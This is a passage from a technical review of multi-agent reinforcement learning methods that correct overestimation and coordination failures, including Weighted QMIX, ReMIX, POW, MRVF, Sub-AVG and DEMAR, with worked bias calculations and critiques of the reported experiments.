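or 99ε at γ = 0.99. The bound that Amaya-Corredor and colleagues give for imperfect coordination, ε/(1 − γ), is slightly looser. If noise instead adds a constant c to every maximum and the search loses a constant m, the accumulated error is γ(c − m)/(1 − γ), so even a small imbalance between them can become large.

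No fixed ε bounds the shortfall of max-plus on a graph with cycles. In the three-agent example, it falls short of the maximum by 1.8, and multiplying all the payoffs by ten increases the shortfall to 18. A small average shortfall on test states does not establish a bound, which must hold in every state and for all the values the learner passes through. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues report near-optimal results from ten rounds of damped Max-Sum with up to ten agents, but they observed this on their own task and it does not guarantee a bound.

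An unreliable search can also prevent learning from settling. Changing every estimate by at most 0.01 changes the exact maximum by at most 0.01, but it can make an approximate search return a different joint action with a very different value. The update is therefore no longer guaranteed to be a contraction. If the estimates fit their targets exactly and rewards are at most R in absolute value, values that start within ±R/(1 − γ) still stay there, because every target uses the value of an actual joint action. A tighter bound would require a guarantee on the search.

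A developer can check the search on a frozen network by repeating it with ten times as many samples or message-passing rounds and keeping the best joint action found. If Q_tot increases, the original search fell short of the maximum by at least that amount. The developer can then play the old and new joint actions from the same states in the simulator and compare the returns. If the estimates rise but the returns do not, the extra search is mostly finding noise in the network's value estimates.

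## Weighting good joint actions more heavily in the loss

Weighted QMIX (Rashid et al., 2020) combines a monotonic Q_tot, which is easy to maximise, with an unrestricted network that can represent the right values. It also weights the loss so that the monotonic function fits the joint actions that might be best more closely than the rest.

### Two networks and one target

The unrestricted network, Q̂*, is a critic, meaning that it evaluates joint actions but does not choose them. Q_tot is an ordinary QMIX. In the next state, Q_tot proposes a joint action and the critic supplies its value:

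y = r + γ Q̂*(s′, argmax_u′ Q_tot(s′, u′))

Both networks train towards y. The critic minimises the plain squared error, while Q_tot minimises

w(s, u) (y − Q_tot(s, u))²

The weight w is 1 for promising joint actions and a smaller constant, α, for the rest. After training, the agents need only their utilities.

The team plays only the greedy joint action, so errors in the values of other joint actions matter only if they change which one is greedy. The loss must still give the others positive weights, because Q_tot has to be trained to assign them lower values.

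Rashid and colleagues analysed two weighting rules. Central weighting gives a weight of 1 to the best joint action and α to all others. Optimistic weighting gives a weight of 1 to every joint action that Q_tot currently underestimates, because any of them might be the best, and α to the rest.

In the 3×3 payoff matrix, the reward is 8 for (A, A) and −12 when only one agent plays A. With equal weights, the correct fit has an error of 288, only slightly lower than the 320 for the wrong fit that trained QMIX learned. With central weights and α = 0.1, the errors are 28.8 and 262.4. Nearly all of the wrong fit's error then comes from valuing (A, A) at −8 instead of 8.

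### What the theorems prove

Rashid and colleagues' two theorems state that, for a small enough α, each rule gives a Q_tot with the right best joint action. The proof compares two losses. Let Δ be the gap between the best value and the next best, and D the difference between the largest and smallest rewards. If Q_tot ranks the best joint action first, it can match that value exactly, and all the remaining error has weight α. The loss is then at most αKⁿD²/(1 − γ)². If Q_tot ranks another joint action first, it underestimates the best one by at least Δ at full weight, so the loss is at least Δ². The right ranking therefore wins if

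α < Δ²(1 − γ)² / (D²Kⁿ)

For five marines with 248,832 joint actions and γ = 0.99, α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ even if Δ were as large as D. The experiments used α values from 0.1 to 0.75. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so these values may work, but the proof does not cover them.

If maximising Q_tot always yields the critic's best joint action, y contains the exact maximum and the critic converges to the optimal values. The argument assumes that every agent sees the state and that each update minimises the loss exactly over all joint actions. Amato notes that it does not extend to partial observation or to neural networks.

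The proof also overlooks ties. Consider this game:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 4 | 0 |
| Agent 1: B | 3 | 2 |

Central weighting gives (A, A) a weight of 1. If Q_tot ranks A above B for Agent 1, it must do so whatever Agent 2 plays, so it has to replace the 0 and the 2 with their average, which gives a loss of 2α. If it ranks B above A, it only has to give (B, A) the same value as (A, A), which gives a loss of α/(1 + α). The second loss is smaller for every α. (A, A) and (B, A) then tie for the highest Q_tot, but Agent 1's utility is higher for B, so the agents play (B, A) and receive a reward of 3. In a longer task, using the critic's value for (B, A) would make the maximum in the target too low by 1. Optimistic weighting fails on this game in the same way.

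### The deep version and its experiments

Finding the critic's best joint action would require a full search, so CW-QMIX, the deep version of central weighting, uses an approximation. It gives a joint action a weight of 1 if the action is Q_tot's greedy choice, or if the action's target y exceeds the critic's value for the greedy choice. The optimistic version, OW-QMIX, gives a weight of 1 whenever y exceeds Q_tot(s, u). Both rules rely on a single sampled y, so a reward that is high by chance can change the weight.

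Rashid and colleagues first tested both weighted versions of QMIX on the predator-prey task with eight agents and a penalty of 2 for a lone capture attempt. Both versions solved it, while QMIX and two actor-critic methods failed. Adding only the critic or only the weights to QMIX was not enough.

A later experiment makes this result less decisive. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that plain QMIX also learned to capture prey at this penalty when exploration declined over a million steps instead of 50,000. It still failed at a penalty of 5. The slower decline helps because two agents are more likely to attempt a capture together before both learn to avoid it.

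On SMAC, Rashid and colleagues lowered ε from 1 to 0.05 over a million steps, which fills the buffer with poor joint actions. Both weighted versions clearly beat all the baselines on 3s5z and 5m_vs_6m. On bane_vs_bane, a map with 24 agents, the weighted versions succeeded with either exploration schedule, whereas QMIX did not. On 6h_vs_8z, only the weighted versions with the longer schedule learned a good policy.

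The ranking reversed on corridor, where only QMIX with long exploration won any battles. Rashid and colleagues then changed the critic's first layer so that a hypernetwork computed its weights from the state and a softmax made the weights in each column positive and sum to 1. Performance improved greatly, so the critic's architecture was at least part of the problem. The softmax also limits how strongly that layer can amplify its inputs, but the experiment does not show whether this caused the improvement.

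The best α on SMAC was 0.75 for CW-QMIX and 0.5 for OW-QMIX, and much smaller values hurt performance considerably. A small α gives most of the data almost no weight in the loss.

### Optimism in independent learners

Optimistic weighting resembles older methods for independent learners. These agents each run Q-learning on their own actions and treat their teammates as part of the environment. A good action looks bad to such an agent whenever a teammate explores. In the 3×3 game, each agent therefore learns to avoid A when its teammate acts randomly.

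Distributed Q-learning, which Amato traces to 2000, never lowers a value. It learns the optimal values in a deterministic task that the agents observe fully, but the agents must also remember which actions produced the latest increases to coordinate on the same optimum.

Hysteretic Q-learning (2007) does lower values, but more slowly than it raises them. Suppose the rate for decreases is α times the rate for increases. The value m of action A in the 3×3 game then settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

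8 − m = 2α(m + 12)

At α = 0.1, A settles at 4.67 and B at −0.57, so each agent now prefers A. *Likelihood Quantile Networks for Coordinating Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the method as injecting overestimation to improve independent learning.

Lenient Q-learning reduces the optimism as experience accumulates. It ignores a downward update with probability 1 − exp(−KT), where K is a constant (not the number of actions) and T is a temperature that shrinks each time the agent updates that action's value. If KT starts at 2 and each update multiplies T by 0.99, the agent ignores 86% of downward updates at first and about 1% after 500 updates. However, each pair of history and action needs its own temperature, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

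### The cost under random rewards

An optimistic learner cannot tell a teammate's mistake from bad luck. Suppose an action pays +1 or −1 at even odds. Its true value is 0, but with weight α on downward errors the estimate settles where 1 − m = α(1 + m), which gives

m = (1 − α)/(1 + α)

This is 0.82 at α = 0.1, 0.33 at α = 0.5 and 0.14 at α = 0.75. More data does not remove the error. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describe hysteretic learners settling on inferior policies when rewards are random. To remedy this, the 2017 paper brings the two learning rates closer together for steps near the end of an episode.

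In Weighted QMIX, the same bias can lower the target. Suppose the alternative to this gamble is an action that always gives a reward of 0.5. At α = 0.1, OW-QMIX estimates the gamble's value at 0.82 and selects it. The critic's loss is unweighted, so its estimate for the gamble is correctly 0. The target uses that estimate, which makes its maximum 0.5 too low. Setting the weights by comparing Q_tot with the critic's estimate instead of the sampled y would avoid this, because lucky and unlucky outcomes of the same joint action would then get the same weight.

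### Whether a borrowed maximiser curbs overestimation

Q_tot selects the joint action and the critic, Q̂*, evaluates it. This resembles Double DQN, except that the two networks have different structures instead of being newer and older copies of the same network. For a given critic, the target can never exceed the one given by an exact search for the maximum of Q̂*. The remaining upward bias depends on whether the two networks make the same errors.

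In the earlier example, five agents have ten equally good actions each, and Q_tot sums their utilities. If the error in Q_tot is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, its maximum is 3.44σ too high on average. A critic whose errors are independent of those in Q_tot would evaluate the selected joint action correctly on average. If the critic's errors have the same standard deviation and a correlation of ρ with those in Q_tot, the bias is 3.44ρσ. Both networks learn from the same transitions and targets, so ρ is unlikely to be near zero.

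Rashid and colleagues did not measure overestimation, but Pan and colleagues found a large and rapidly growing bias in Weighted QMIX on the MPE predator-prey task. Using another network's maximising action in the critic's targets therefore did not control the values there, possibly because those targets still depend on the critic's own estimates. Errors can then feed back between successive states even when action selection adds no bias.

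The optimism in Q_tot affects the targets only through the joint action it selects. An inflated Q_tot therefore does not imply inflated targets, so anyone diagnosing Weighted QMIX should log the critic's values separately. Hysteretic deep Q-learning does not separate the optimistic values from the targets in this way. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) warns that optimistic updates can worsen overestimation in deep Q-learning and reports experiments in which they did not improve the underlying method.

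### Weights derived from regret

Weighted QMIX has only two weights, and its authors chose them by intuition. Mei, Zhou and Lan (2023), in *ReMIX*, derived a continuous weight by minimising an upper bound on regret, the return a policy loses compared with the optimal one. When Q_tot is above y, the weight is approximately 0. Otherwise, it is proportional to

(y − Q_tot) × exp(Q̂* − Q_tot) × (Σ_i (1 − π_i)/g_i − 1)

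where g_i is agent i's mixing gradient and π_i is the probability of its action under a policy that favours high utilities. The first two factors give more weight to larger underestimates, much as optimistic weighting does. The third gives more weight where the mixing gradients are small. (The derivation has a fourth factor, for how often the current policy would reach the transition, which the algorithm omits because it is hard to estimate.)

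The third factor can become negative. For five agents with mixing gradients of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 and π_i = 0.5, it is 1.92, but if the gradients are ten times as large, it is −0.71. The algorithm keeps all weights positive by rescaling them to a fixed range, such as 0.1 to 1. But if the rescaling preserves their order, the largest underestimates get the smallest weights when the factor is negative. The formula is therefore least reliable when mixing gradients have grown out of control.

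In predator-prey, ReMIX learned faster than Weighted QMIX at every penalty that Mei and colleagues tested. It also had the highest win rates on two very hard SMAC maps, MMM2 and 6h_vs_8z, though plain QMIX learned fastest on the corridor map. Removing the mixing-gradient factor reduced the final win rate on MMM2 to around 60%, and removing the first factor reduced it to below 10%. In predator-prey, the team learned an inferior policy when the minimum weight was raised from 0.1 to 0.5.

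### Recognising candidates for the best joint action

*Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces POW, which trains a third value function, Q_r, to decide which joint actions to weight more heavily. The method is called POW-QMIX when the monotonic part is QMIX. Q_r has a form like QPLEX's and uses the agents' current utilities without changing them. It can give any joint action a low value, but it cannot give any joint action a higher value than the agents' greedy choice.

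The joint actions whose Q_r values reach this cap, within a small tolerance, form the candidate set. Suppose the agents in the 3×3 game currently choose (B, B), whose payoff is 0. The payoff of (A, A) is 8, but Q_r cannot value it above (B, B), so the best fit gives both a value of 4 and fits everything else exactly. Q_tot then trains only on (A, A) and (B, B), with α = 0 for the rest, and can fit both payoffs. If the agents then choose (C, C), which received no training in this round, it enters the candidate set and its value falls.

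Once Q_r has converged, the set always contains the best joint action. Huang and colleagues also state that Q_tot recovers the optimal policy if the set shrinks to only optimal joint actions, but they assume that it shrinks this way and don't prove it. The weights depend on learned values rather than on a single y, so they should be less sensitive to lucky rewards than OW-QMIX's weights.

Huang and colleagues tested a harder version of the 3×3 game in which (C, C) has a payoff of 7.9. OW-QMIX chose (C, C), with a Q_tot of 16.79, although no payoff exceeds 8. POW-QMIX found (A, A). They report that CW-QMIX did too, but its printed values are almost identical to those for POW-QMIX, which looks like a copying error.

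Their larger experiments averaged five runs per method:

| Method | Predator-prey return, penalty 4 | Predator-prey return, penalty 5 | Win rate, corridor | Win rate, MMM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 0 | 0 | 69% | 98% |
| CW-QMIX | 16 | 8 | 79% | 92% |
| OW-QMIX | 8 | 0 | 70% | 98% |
| POW-QMIX | 40 | 40 | 95% | 98% |

Returns of 16 and 8 are consistent with two and one fully successful runs out of five, so the older methods may succeed or fail by chance. Both methods also do well on the corridor map in Huang and colleagues' experiments, although they failed there in 2020. Huang and colleagues used a newer code base and tuned the settings for each method, so implementation may matter as much on this map as the weighting rule. POW adds 15–20% to training time. Enlarging the other methods' networks to the same size did not close the performance gap.

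### Suboptimal stable points

The weights in CW-QMIX depend on the current greedy joint action, and changing the weights can change that joint action. Tao and colleagues analyse this as a repeated process. They fix the greedy joint action, compute the weights it implies, minimise the loss exactly, and find the new greedy joint action. If the greedy joint action hasn't changed, it is a stable point, where training can settle. A stable point is strong if every minimiser of the loss preserves it and weak if only some do.

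They give a payoff matrix in which the best joint action is not stable under CW-QMIX for any α. The same is true of the 2×2 game above. If the agents play (A, A), the weights lead them to switch to (B, A). Once they play (B, A), both joint actions have a weight of 1, and the loss is 0.5 for giving them equal values and 2α for ranking A first. If α is below 0.25, the agents switch back to (A, A) and the cycle repeats, but if α is above 0.25, they stay at (B, A).

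QPLEX can represent the right values, but Tao and colleagues found games in which it also has inferior stable points, so the outcome depends on where training starts. ResQ adds a correction to a monotonic function for every joint action except the greedy one. Its only stable point is the best joint action, but the stability is always weak, so training can reach that action and then move away from it.

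Their remedy, MRVF, chooses a joint action in several rounds. The first round works like QMIX with the critic's values as targets. Each later round trains on

max(Q̂*(s, u) − Q̂*(s, u_prev), 0)

where u_prev is the previous round's choice. Suppose the 3×3 game pays 8, 3 and 5 on the diagonal, and the first round selects (C, C), worth 5. The second round's targets are 3 for (A, A) and 0 for everything else, which a monotonic function can represent exactly. Tao and colleagues proved that an ideal QMIX does not settle on a joint action with the lowest target if exploration is rare enough and randomises the whole joint action at once. With an accurate critic, each round therefore improves on the last until it reaches the best joint action.

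In random games with three agents and five actions each, MRVF always found the best joint action, while Weighted QMIX had moderate returns. With five agents and eight actions each, MRVF also often failed to find the best joint action. In predator-prey, all methods performed well without a penalty. With a penalty of 5, MRVF performed clearly best, and agents trained with the other methods mostly avoided capture attempts.

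The comparison is not entirely even. In MRVF, each agent's network receives the whole team's choice from the previous round, and the critic determines when to stop. The agents therefore need to communicate during execution, which QMIX does not require.

On SMAC, MRVF was best or nearly best in six scenarios, QMIX in three and Weighted QMIX in one. Tao and colleagues attribute Weighted QMIX's weak result to a critic that barely distinguishes actions, exploration that stays close to the current joint action, and weights that waste data. Changing the critic and the exploration did improve Weighted QMIX on 3s_vs_5z. But Tao and colleagues set α to 0.1 throughout, and Rashid and colleagues had found that much larger values worked better on SMAC. Part of the gap probably comes from this setting.

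MRVF may also bring back some of the upward bias that a separate maximiser avoids. It accepts a later round's joint action only if the critic gives it a higher value, and the same critic then provides the value used in the target. If two candidates are equally good and the critic's errors on them are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, choosing the higher estimate adds 0.56σ to the value on average.

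## Lowering targets with double estimators and ensembles

Weighted QMIX uses a separate critic to evaluate the selected joint action because the critic can represent values that a monotonic function cannot. Using more than one network can also reduce the bias from noise, even if all the networks have the same form. The reduction depends on how much their errors differ and how the learner combines their estimates.

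### When two networks share their errors

The Double DQN rule selects an action with the online network and evaluates it with the target network. Like Weighted QMIX's separate critic, it removes only the bias from errors that the two networks do not share. If their errors are Gaussian with the same standard deviation s and have correlation ρ, the rule leaves ρ times the bias of an ordinary maximum. For one agent with ten equally good actions, the remaining bias is 1.54ρs instead of 1.54s. At ρ = 0.9, the rule removes only a tenth of the bias. Just after the online network is copied to the target network, the two are identical and the rule removes none of the bias.

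Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sub-AVG*, pointed out that the rule only changes the target if the two networks disagree about the greedy action. They thought this might be rare when all the agents share one network that generalises strongly. With VDN, the rule lowers the maximum by

Σ_i [max_a Q_i⁻(a) − Q_i⁻(a_i*)]

where Q_i⁻ is agent i's utility under the target network and a_i* is its greedy action under the online network. Agents for which the networks agree contribute nothing to the sum. The share of agents for which they disagree is easy to log, and it shows whether the rule is doing anything at all.

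### Weighted double estimators

Two networks with fully independent errors create the opposite problem. The selecting network sometimes picks an inferior action, and the other network then gives that action's lower value, so the target is too low on average. Zheng, Hao and Zhang (2018), in *Weighted Double Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Cooperative Environments*, combined the two estimates to offset these biases. Their method, WDDQN, trains two networks, U and V, and updates one of them at random at each step. When it updates U, the value in the target is

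βQ_U(s′, a*) + (1 − β)Q_V(s′, a*), where a* = argmax_a Q_U(s′, a)

U selected the action, so its estimate is biased upward, while the estimate from V is biased downward. The formula gives the ordinary maximum at β = 1 and the double estimator at β = 0.

The best β depends on how far apart the actions are. For two actions whose true values differ by g, with independent errors uniform between −b and b in both networks, the earlier formula puts the ordinary maximum (2b − g)³/(24b²) too high. The double estimator picks the worse action with probability (2b − g)²/(8b²) and loses g each time. The two biases cancel at

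β = 3g/(2b + 2g)

For b = 1, this is 0.25 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.75 at a gap of 1. If the actions are tied, the double estimator is already unbiased and β should be 0. No constant β is right in every state, so WDDQN recalculates β with a heuristic that depends on a constant c.

Zheng and colleagues tested WDDQN on agents that learned independently. In one game, two agents had to enter a goal cell together. One goal gave a reward of 80, another gave 10, and failing to coordinate brought a penalty of 1. With the weighted estimator alone, the agents did not find a cooperative policy. Adding a lenient reward network, which predicts rewards optimistically early in training, let them find the best one. Replaying the last steps of each episode more often sped up learning. In a noisy grid world with a single agent, the weighted estimator reached a better policy than Double DQN in far fewer episodes.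 The estimator seems to help with random rewards but not with coordination.

λWD QMIX, which Li and colleagues list among the remedies designed for teams, applies the same kind of mixture to each agent's utility in QMIX's target. It uses the online and target networks as its two estimators, so it needs no extra network. It also uses multi-step targets, which include several observed rewards before the learner's own estimate.

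Experiments on four difficult SMAC maps tested these parts separately. Adding the Double DQN rule to a QMIX without it raised the average win rate by 27%, and the weighted mixture raised it by a further 9.5%. Multi-step targets alone raised it by 23.9% over the same QMIX. The usual baseline already includes the Double DQN rule, so the 27% gain does not apply to it. The gain from weighting is hard to interpret because win rates rose as c increased, which moves the mixture towards Double DQN, yet Double DQN itself did worse.

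These results are consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that Double DQN was ineffective in multi-agent Q-learning. On SMAC, QMIX's bias is often moderate, so a small reduction can matter. In predator-prey, the values keep growing, and lowering each maximum slightly does not stop the feedback that drives them up.

### Taking the smaller of two critics

A simpler way to lower the target is to compute two estimates and use the smaller one. The single-agent method TD3 does this with two critics. Ackermann, Osa and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics*, extended it to teams as MATD3. Each agent i has two critics that take every agent's action as input, and both train towards

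y_i = r_i + γ min(Q_i,1(s′, u′), Q_i,2(s′, u′))

The agents' trained policies choose u′, with a little noise added. If the critics' errors at u′ are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the smaller estimate is too low by 0.56σ on average. A correlation of ρ between the errors multiplies this bias by √(1 − ρ). Choosing u′ with the trained policies can still add an upward bias, because they tend to choose actions that a critic overvalues.

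Ackermann and colleagues measured the bias on the MPE task cooperative navigation, with five runs per method. MADDPG, which has one critic per agent, overestimated in some runs, especially early in training, and those runs ended with much worse policies. MATD3 underestimated and earned higher returns. In a separate comparison with 20 runs, MATD3 learned cooperative navigation faster but finished about level with MADDPG. On a communication task, it finished clearly ahead.

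Using the smaller of the two critics' estimates is not the only possible reason for these gains. MATD3 also updates its policies less often, and Ackermann and colleagues found that this change alone improved results on the cooperative task where they tested it. They chose MATD3's settings with a grid search and used MADDPG's published settings, which its developers had tuned on the same tasks. They also found no significant relationship between overestimation and the number of agents.

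One argument for taking the minimum is that underestimation does less harm than overestimation, because a policy favours overvalued actions, whose inflated values then enter later targets, and avoids undervalued ones. This holds for errors on individual actions, but the minimum also lowers the value of the action that the policy chooses, and that error does enter later targets. At γ = 0.99, an average shortfall of 0.56σ at every backup accumulates to about 56σ.

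Agents try overvalued actions and collect data that lowers their values, but they may never return to an undervalued action to correct its value. This matters most in tasks like the 3×3 payoff matrix, where action A is rewarded only if both agents choose it. The critics will probably disagree most about joint actions that are rare in the data, so taking the minimum lowers those values most.

### Sub-AVG

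Wu and colleagues wanted a lower target without replacing overestimation with underestimation. Sub-AVG keeps the last M copies of the target network and computes the value of a joint action with each. It discards every value above the average of the M values and averages the rest. If Q_sub(s′, u′) is the result, the target is

y = r + γ max_u′ Q_sub(s′, u′)

With two copies, Sub-AVG uses the smaller value. With three copies whose errors are independent and Gaussian, the result for a given joint action is 0.73σ too low on average, and with many copies it approaches 0.80σ too low. Sub-AVG is meant to keep the target above the true value, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. In practice, successive copies of one network share most of their errors, so the reduction will be much smaller.

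When values are rising, however, the older copies give the lower values, so Sub-AVG mostly averages old networks. With ten copies and steady growth, it keeps the five oldest, which are on average seven copies behind the newest. If copies are 200 episodes apart, this delays the target by 1,400 episodes. The delay can slow runaway values, but it does not remove the feedback that causes them.

Wu and colleagues reported lower estimates and better policies on SMAC. The λWD QMIX experiments used their code with five copies, and there Sub-AVG also beat QMIX and learned quickly on three of the four maps.

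### Averaging an ensemble

Averaging several networks reduces noise without lowering the estimate of any particular action on average. Ireland and Montana use this in REValueD, where the joint value is the mean of n utilities. Each of the M critics has its own utilities, and all of them train towards

y = r + (γ/n) Σ_i max_a [(1/M) Σ_k Q_i,k(s′, a)]

where Q_i,k is critic k's version of utility i. They state a theorem that the ensemble divides the variance of the target's error by M and leaves its bias unchanged.

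The proof is for a different target. It takes each critic's maximum and then averages the M maxima, whereas REValueD averages the utilities and then takes the maximum. By Jensen's inequality,

max_a [(1/M) Σ_k Q_i,k(s′, a)] ≤ (1/M) Σ_k max_a Q_i,k(s′, a)

Suppose two actions are both worth 5. One critic estimates them at 6 and 4, and the other at 4 and 6. The average of the two maxima is 6, but the maximum of the two averages is 5, the correct value. These two quantities are equal only if some action is the best one for every critic.

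REValueD's bias can therefore fall a long way. Its main experiments used three actions per utility and ten critics. With tied actions and independent errors uniform on (−b, b), one critic overstates each maximum by 0.50b. Averaging ten critics first reduces this to about 0.15b. The variance falls about eightfold instead of tenfold. If the critics' errors are Gaussian and have correlation c, averaging multiplies the bias by

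√(c + (1 − c)/M)

If the correlation between critics' errors is c = 0.5, ten critics remove 26% of the bias, and no number of critics can remove more than 29%. REValueD's critics all train on the same target, so their errors are probably correlated.

When a simulated dog was trained to run, using ten critics raised the average return over ten seeds from 626 to 751. Adding a penalty that keeps each utility close to its value in the target network raised it to 821. With the penalty, the return was 676 with one critic, 815 with five, 835 with fifteen and 823 with twenty. In the easier walker task, three critics were enough. Ireland and Montana attribute the benefit to lower variance, but their target also lowers the bias, and the experiments cannot separate the two effects.

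*Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends VDN and QMIX with EMAX, which gives each agent an ensemble of utility networks and computes targets across them. EMAX also uses the standard deviation of the networks' estimates to guide exploration. This may offset a weakness of minimum-based methods, because disagreement among the networks encourages an agent to try an action instead of lowering the action's value. Any improvement from EMAX could therefore come from better data as well as better targets. *Revisiting Cooperative Off-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also includes averaged targets among its remedies, along with multi-step targets and restricted action representations.

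### DEMAR step by step

DEMAR, the method of Yang and colleagues, takes minima over random subsets of networks and also restrains the mixing network. The idea of random subsets comes from REDQ, a single-agent method. DEMAR has M utility networks per agent and H mixing networks, each with a target copy. One update works as follows:

1. Draw m of the M utility networks and h of the H mixing networks at random.
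2. For each agent and each next action, take the smallest utility among the m target networks. Then take the largest of these minima over the agent's actions.
3. Feed the agents' results into each of the h target mixing networks, and use the smallest output as the next state's value. Multiplying it by γ and adding r gives y.
4. For the stored joint action, average each agent's utility over all M online networks and pass the averages through every online mixing network.
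5. Train every mixing network and all the utility networks towards the same y, with a penalty on each mixing network.

The loss for mixing network j is

(y − Q_tot,j)² + α(Σ|W_j| + Σ|B_j|)

where W_j and B_j are the weights and biases that its hypernetworks generate for the current state. The penalty applies to these outputs, not to the hypernetworks' own parameters. It limits the mixing gradients because agent i's gradient is at most the sum, over the hidden units, of the weight from agent i to the unit times the weight from the unit to the output. With one network of each kind and α = 0, DEMAR is ordinary QMIX.

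The number of networks in the minimum controls the bias, but its effect depends on the gaps between actions. The table compares averages and minima for one agent with ten actions, when each network's errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation s:

| Utilities used in the maximum | Bias, ten tied actions | Bias, one clearly best action |
|---|---|---|
| One network | +1.54s | 0 |
| Average of two | +1.09s | 0 |
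| Average of four | +0.77s | 0 |
| Minimum of two | +0.67s | −0.56s |
| Minimum of four | about 0 | −1.03s |

Taking the minimum across four networks gives a nearly unbiased estimate when all ten actions are tied, but the estimate is more than one standard deviation (s) too low when one action is clearly best. When five agents' values are simply added, this makes the total about 5.1s too low per backup, and the error can accumulate to about 510s at γ = 0.99. Averaging the networks leaves more of the upward bias but does not introduce a downward bias.

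Another weakness of DEMAR's utility ensemble is that the loss uses only the average of each agent's M utilities, so it does not train each network to be accurate. Two networks that both estimate an action's utility at 5 have the same average as two that estimate it at 15 and −5, but the minimum is 5 for the first pair and −5 for the second. Differences left over from the networks' random starting weights can therefore lower the target without representing real uncertainty.

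This weakness affected only one of the seven tasks in the main experiments, because Yang and colleagues used a single utility network in the other six. In those six, the ensemble consisted only of mixing networks, which all received the same utilities. If noise raises an agent's highest utility, every mixing network's output rises or stays the same, so taking the smallest output cannot remove the error and only selects the network that amplifies it least. DEMAR's results on those tasks are therefore mainly evidence for controlling the mixing network, not for correcting the agents' own maxima.

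### Head-to-head results

Yang and colleagues compared DEMAR with QMIX and several variants of it. Two variants replace the maximum with a softer operator, softmax or mellowmax. TD3-QMIX uses the smaller output of two mixing networks. WCU-QMIX does the same in its targets but trains on a weighted average of the two networks' estimates. On SMAC, Yang and colleagues added Sub-AVG and left out softmax because its training collapsed.

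They ran five seeds per method on MPE and six on SMAC, where they added random noise to the inputs. TD3-QMIX and WCU-QMIX failed to control the values on most of the four SMAC maps, and the table omits them from those rows:

| Task | Learning agents | Mixing networks DEMAR drew | α | Other methods that coped | Methods that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple_tag | 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.002 | Softmax, mellowmax, TD3-QMIX, WCU-QMIX | QMIX |
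| simple_world | 4 | 6 of 10 | 0.02 | TD3-QMIX | QMIX, softmax, mellowmax, WCU-QMIX |
| simple_adversary | 2 | 4 of 10 | 0.05 | None | All five |
| 2s3z | 5 | 2 of 3 | 0.002 | Sub-AVG | QMIX, mellowmax |
| 3s5z | 8 | 9 of 10 | 0.001 | Sub-AVG | QMIX, mellowmax |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 2 of 3 | 0.002 | Mellowmax | QMIX, Sub-AVG |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | 3 of 4 | 0.01 | None | QMIX, mellowmax, Sub-AVG |

DEMAR was the only method that learned stably on all seven tasks. It needed its strongest settings on the simple_adversary task, including a minimum over four of ten utility networks.

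In ablations on simple_tag and 5m_vs_6m, both the ensemble and the penalty contributed, and on 5m_vs_6m neither controlled the values alone. This fits the earlier finding that values can still grow through any part of the learner left unconstrained. On simple_adversary, most ensemble sizes prevented severe overestimation. A small α did not fully control the values, while a large one hurt performance.

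The comparison does not include TD3-QMIX or Sub-AVG with DEMAR's penalty added. Testing these would show how much of DEMAR's advantage depends on its ensemble. DEMAR is the same as TD3-QMIX when it has one utility network, takes the minimum over both of its two mixing networks, and has no penalty (α = 0). On six tasks, the two methods therefore differed only in the penalty and the number of mixing networks.

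The tuning also favoured DEMAR to some extent. Yang and colleagues tuned the methods separately on each task. They used a grid search for the baselines, which had at most two settings of their own (TD3-QMIX had none). For DEMAR, which had five, they first raised α until the values were no longer extreme, then adjusted the mixing ensemble, and adjusted the utility ensemble only if overestimation still disrupted learning. This procedure takes less computation than a full grid search, but the extra settings give DEMAR more ways to fit each task. The softmax baseline was also weaker than the method it came from because it left out the penalty based on observed returns that Pan and colleagues had combined with softmax.

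### What the added noise changes

Yang and colleagues added small uniform noise to the observations and the state, which made QMIX fail on all four SMAC maps. Without the noise, QMIX does well on at least three of them. Li and colleagues reported median win rates of 97.9% on 2s3z, 90.2% on 3s5z and 76.0% on 10m_vs_11m. The noisy maps therefore test whether a method prevents a collapse caused by the noise, and give little indication of how much DEMAR would improve an ordinary SMAC run.

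DEMAR may also be particularly well suited to this kind of noise. QMIX's hypernetworks compute the mixing weights from the state, so noise in the state changes those weights directly. DEMAR penalises the weights and takes the smallest of several mixing networks' outputs. Sub-AVG has no such penalty, and its networks are copies of the same network from different points in training. Sub-AVG's failure on two noisy maps is therefore consistent with its good results on standard SMAC.

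DEMAR also stayed stable on 5m_vs_6m and 10m_vs_11m when the noise was Gaussian with a mean and standard deviation of 0.02, so its success is not limited to one noise distribution. The MPE results are stronger evidence of a general problem, because QMIX's values exploded there without any added noise.

### Costs and later tests

Adding a mixing network takes less computation than adding a utility network, because a utility network has to process every agent's history at every step, while a mixing network runs once per step for the whole team. On 10m_vs_11m, DEMAR trained four mixing networks and one set of utilities. On simple_adversary, it trained ten mixing networks and ten utility networks per agent, and stored a target copy of each. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the larger number of parameters may limit DEMAR when there are many agents. When DEMAR uses one utility network, its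 agents need no more computation after training than QMIX's agents.

Sub-AVG trains only one learner, but it must store older copies of that learner and evaluate all of them for every target. MATD3 needs two critics and two target critics for every agent. REValueD took only about 25% longer than the same method without an ensemble, because its implementation runs the ten critics in parallel.

There is little independent evidence for these remedies. Other groups have tested Sub-AVG twice, with good results in the λWD QMIX experiments and mixed results on Yang and colleagues' noisy maps. Li and colleagues' 2026 study of overestimation compared eight earlier methods on SMAC but did not include DEMAR, Sub-AVG or clipped critics. The evidence that DEMAR outperforms the other remedies therefore comes from its developers' own experiments.

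## Softening the maximum and anchoring it to observed returns

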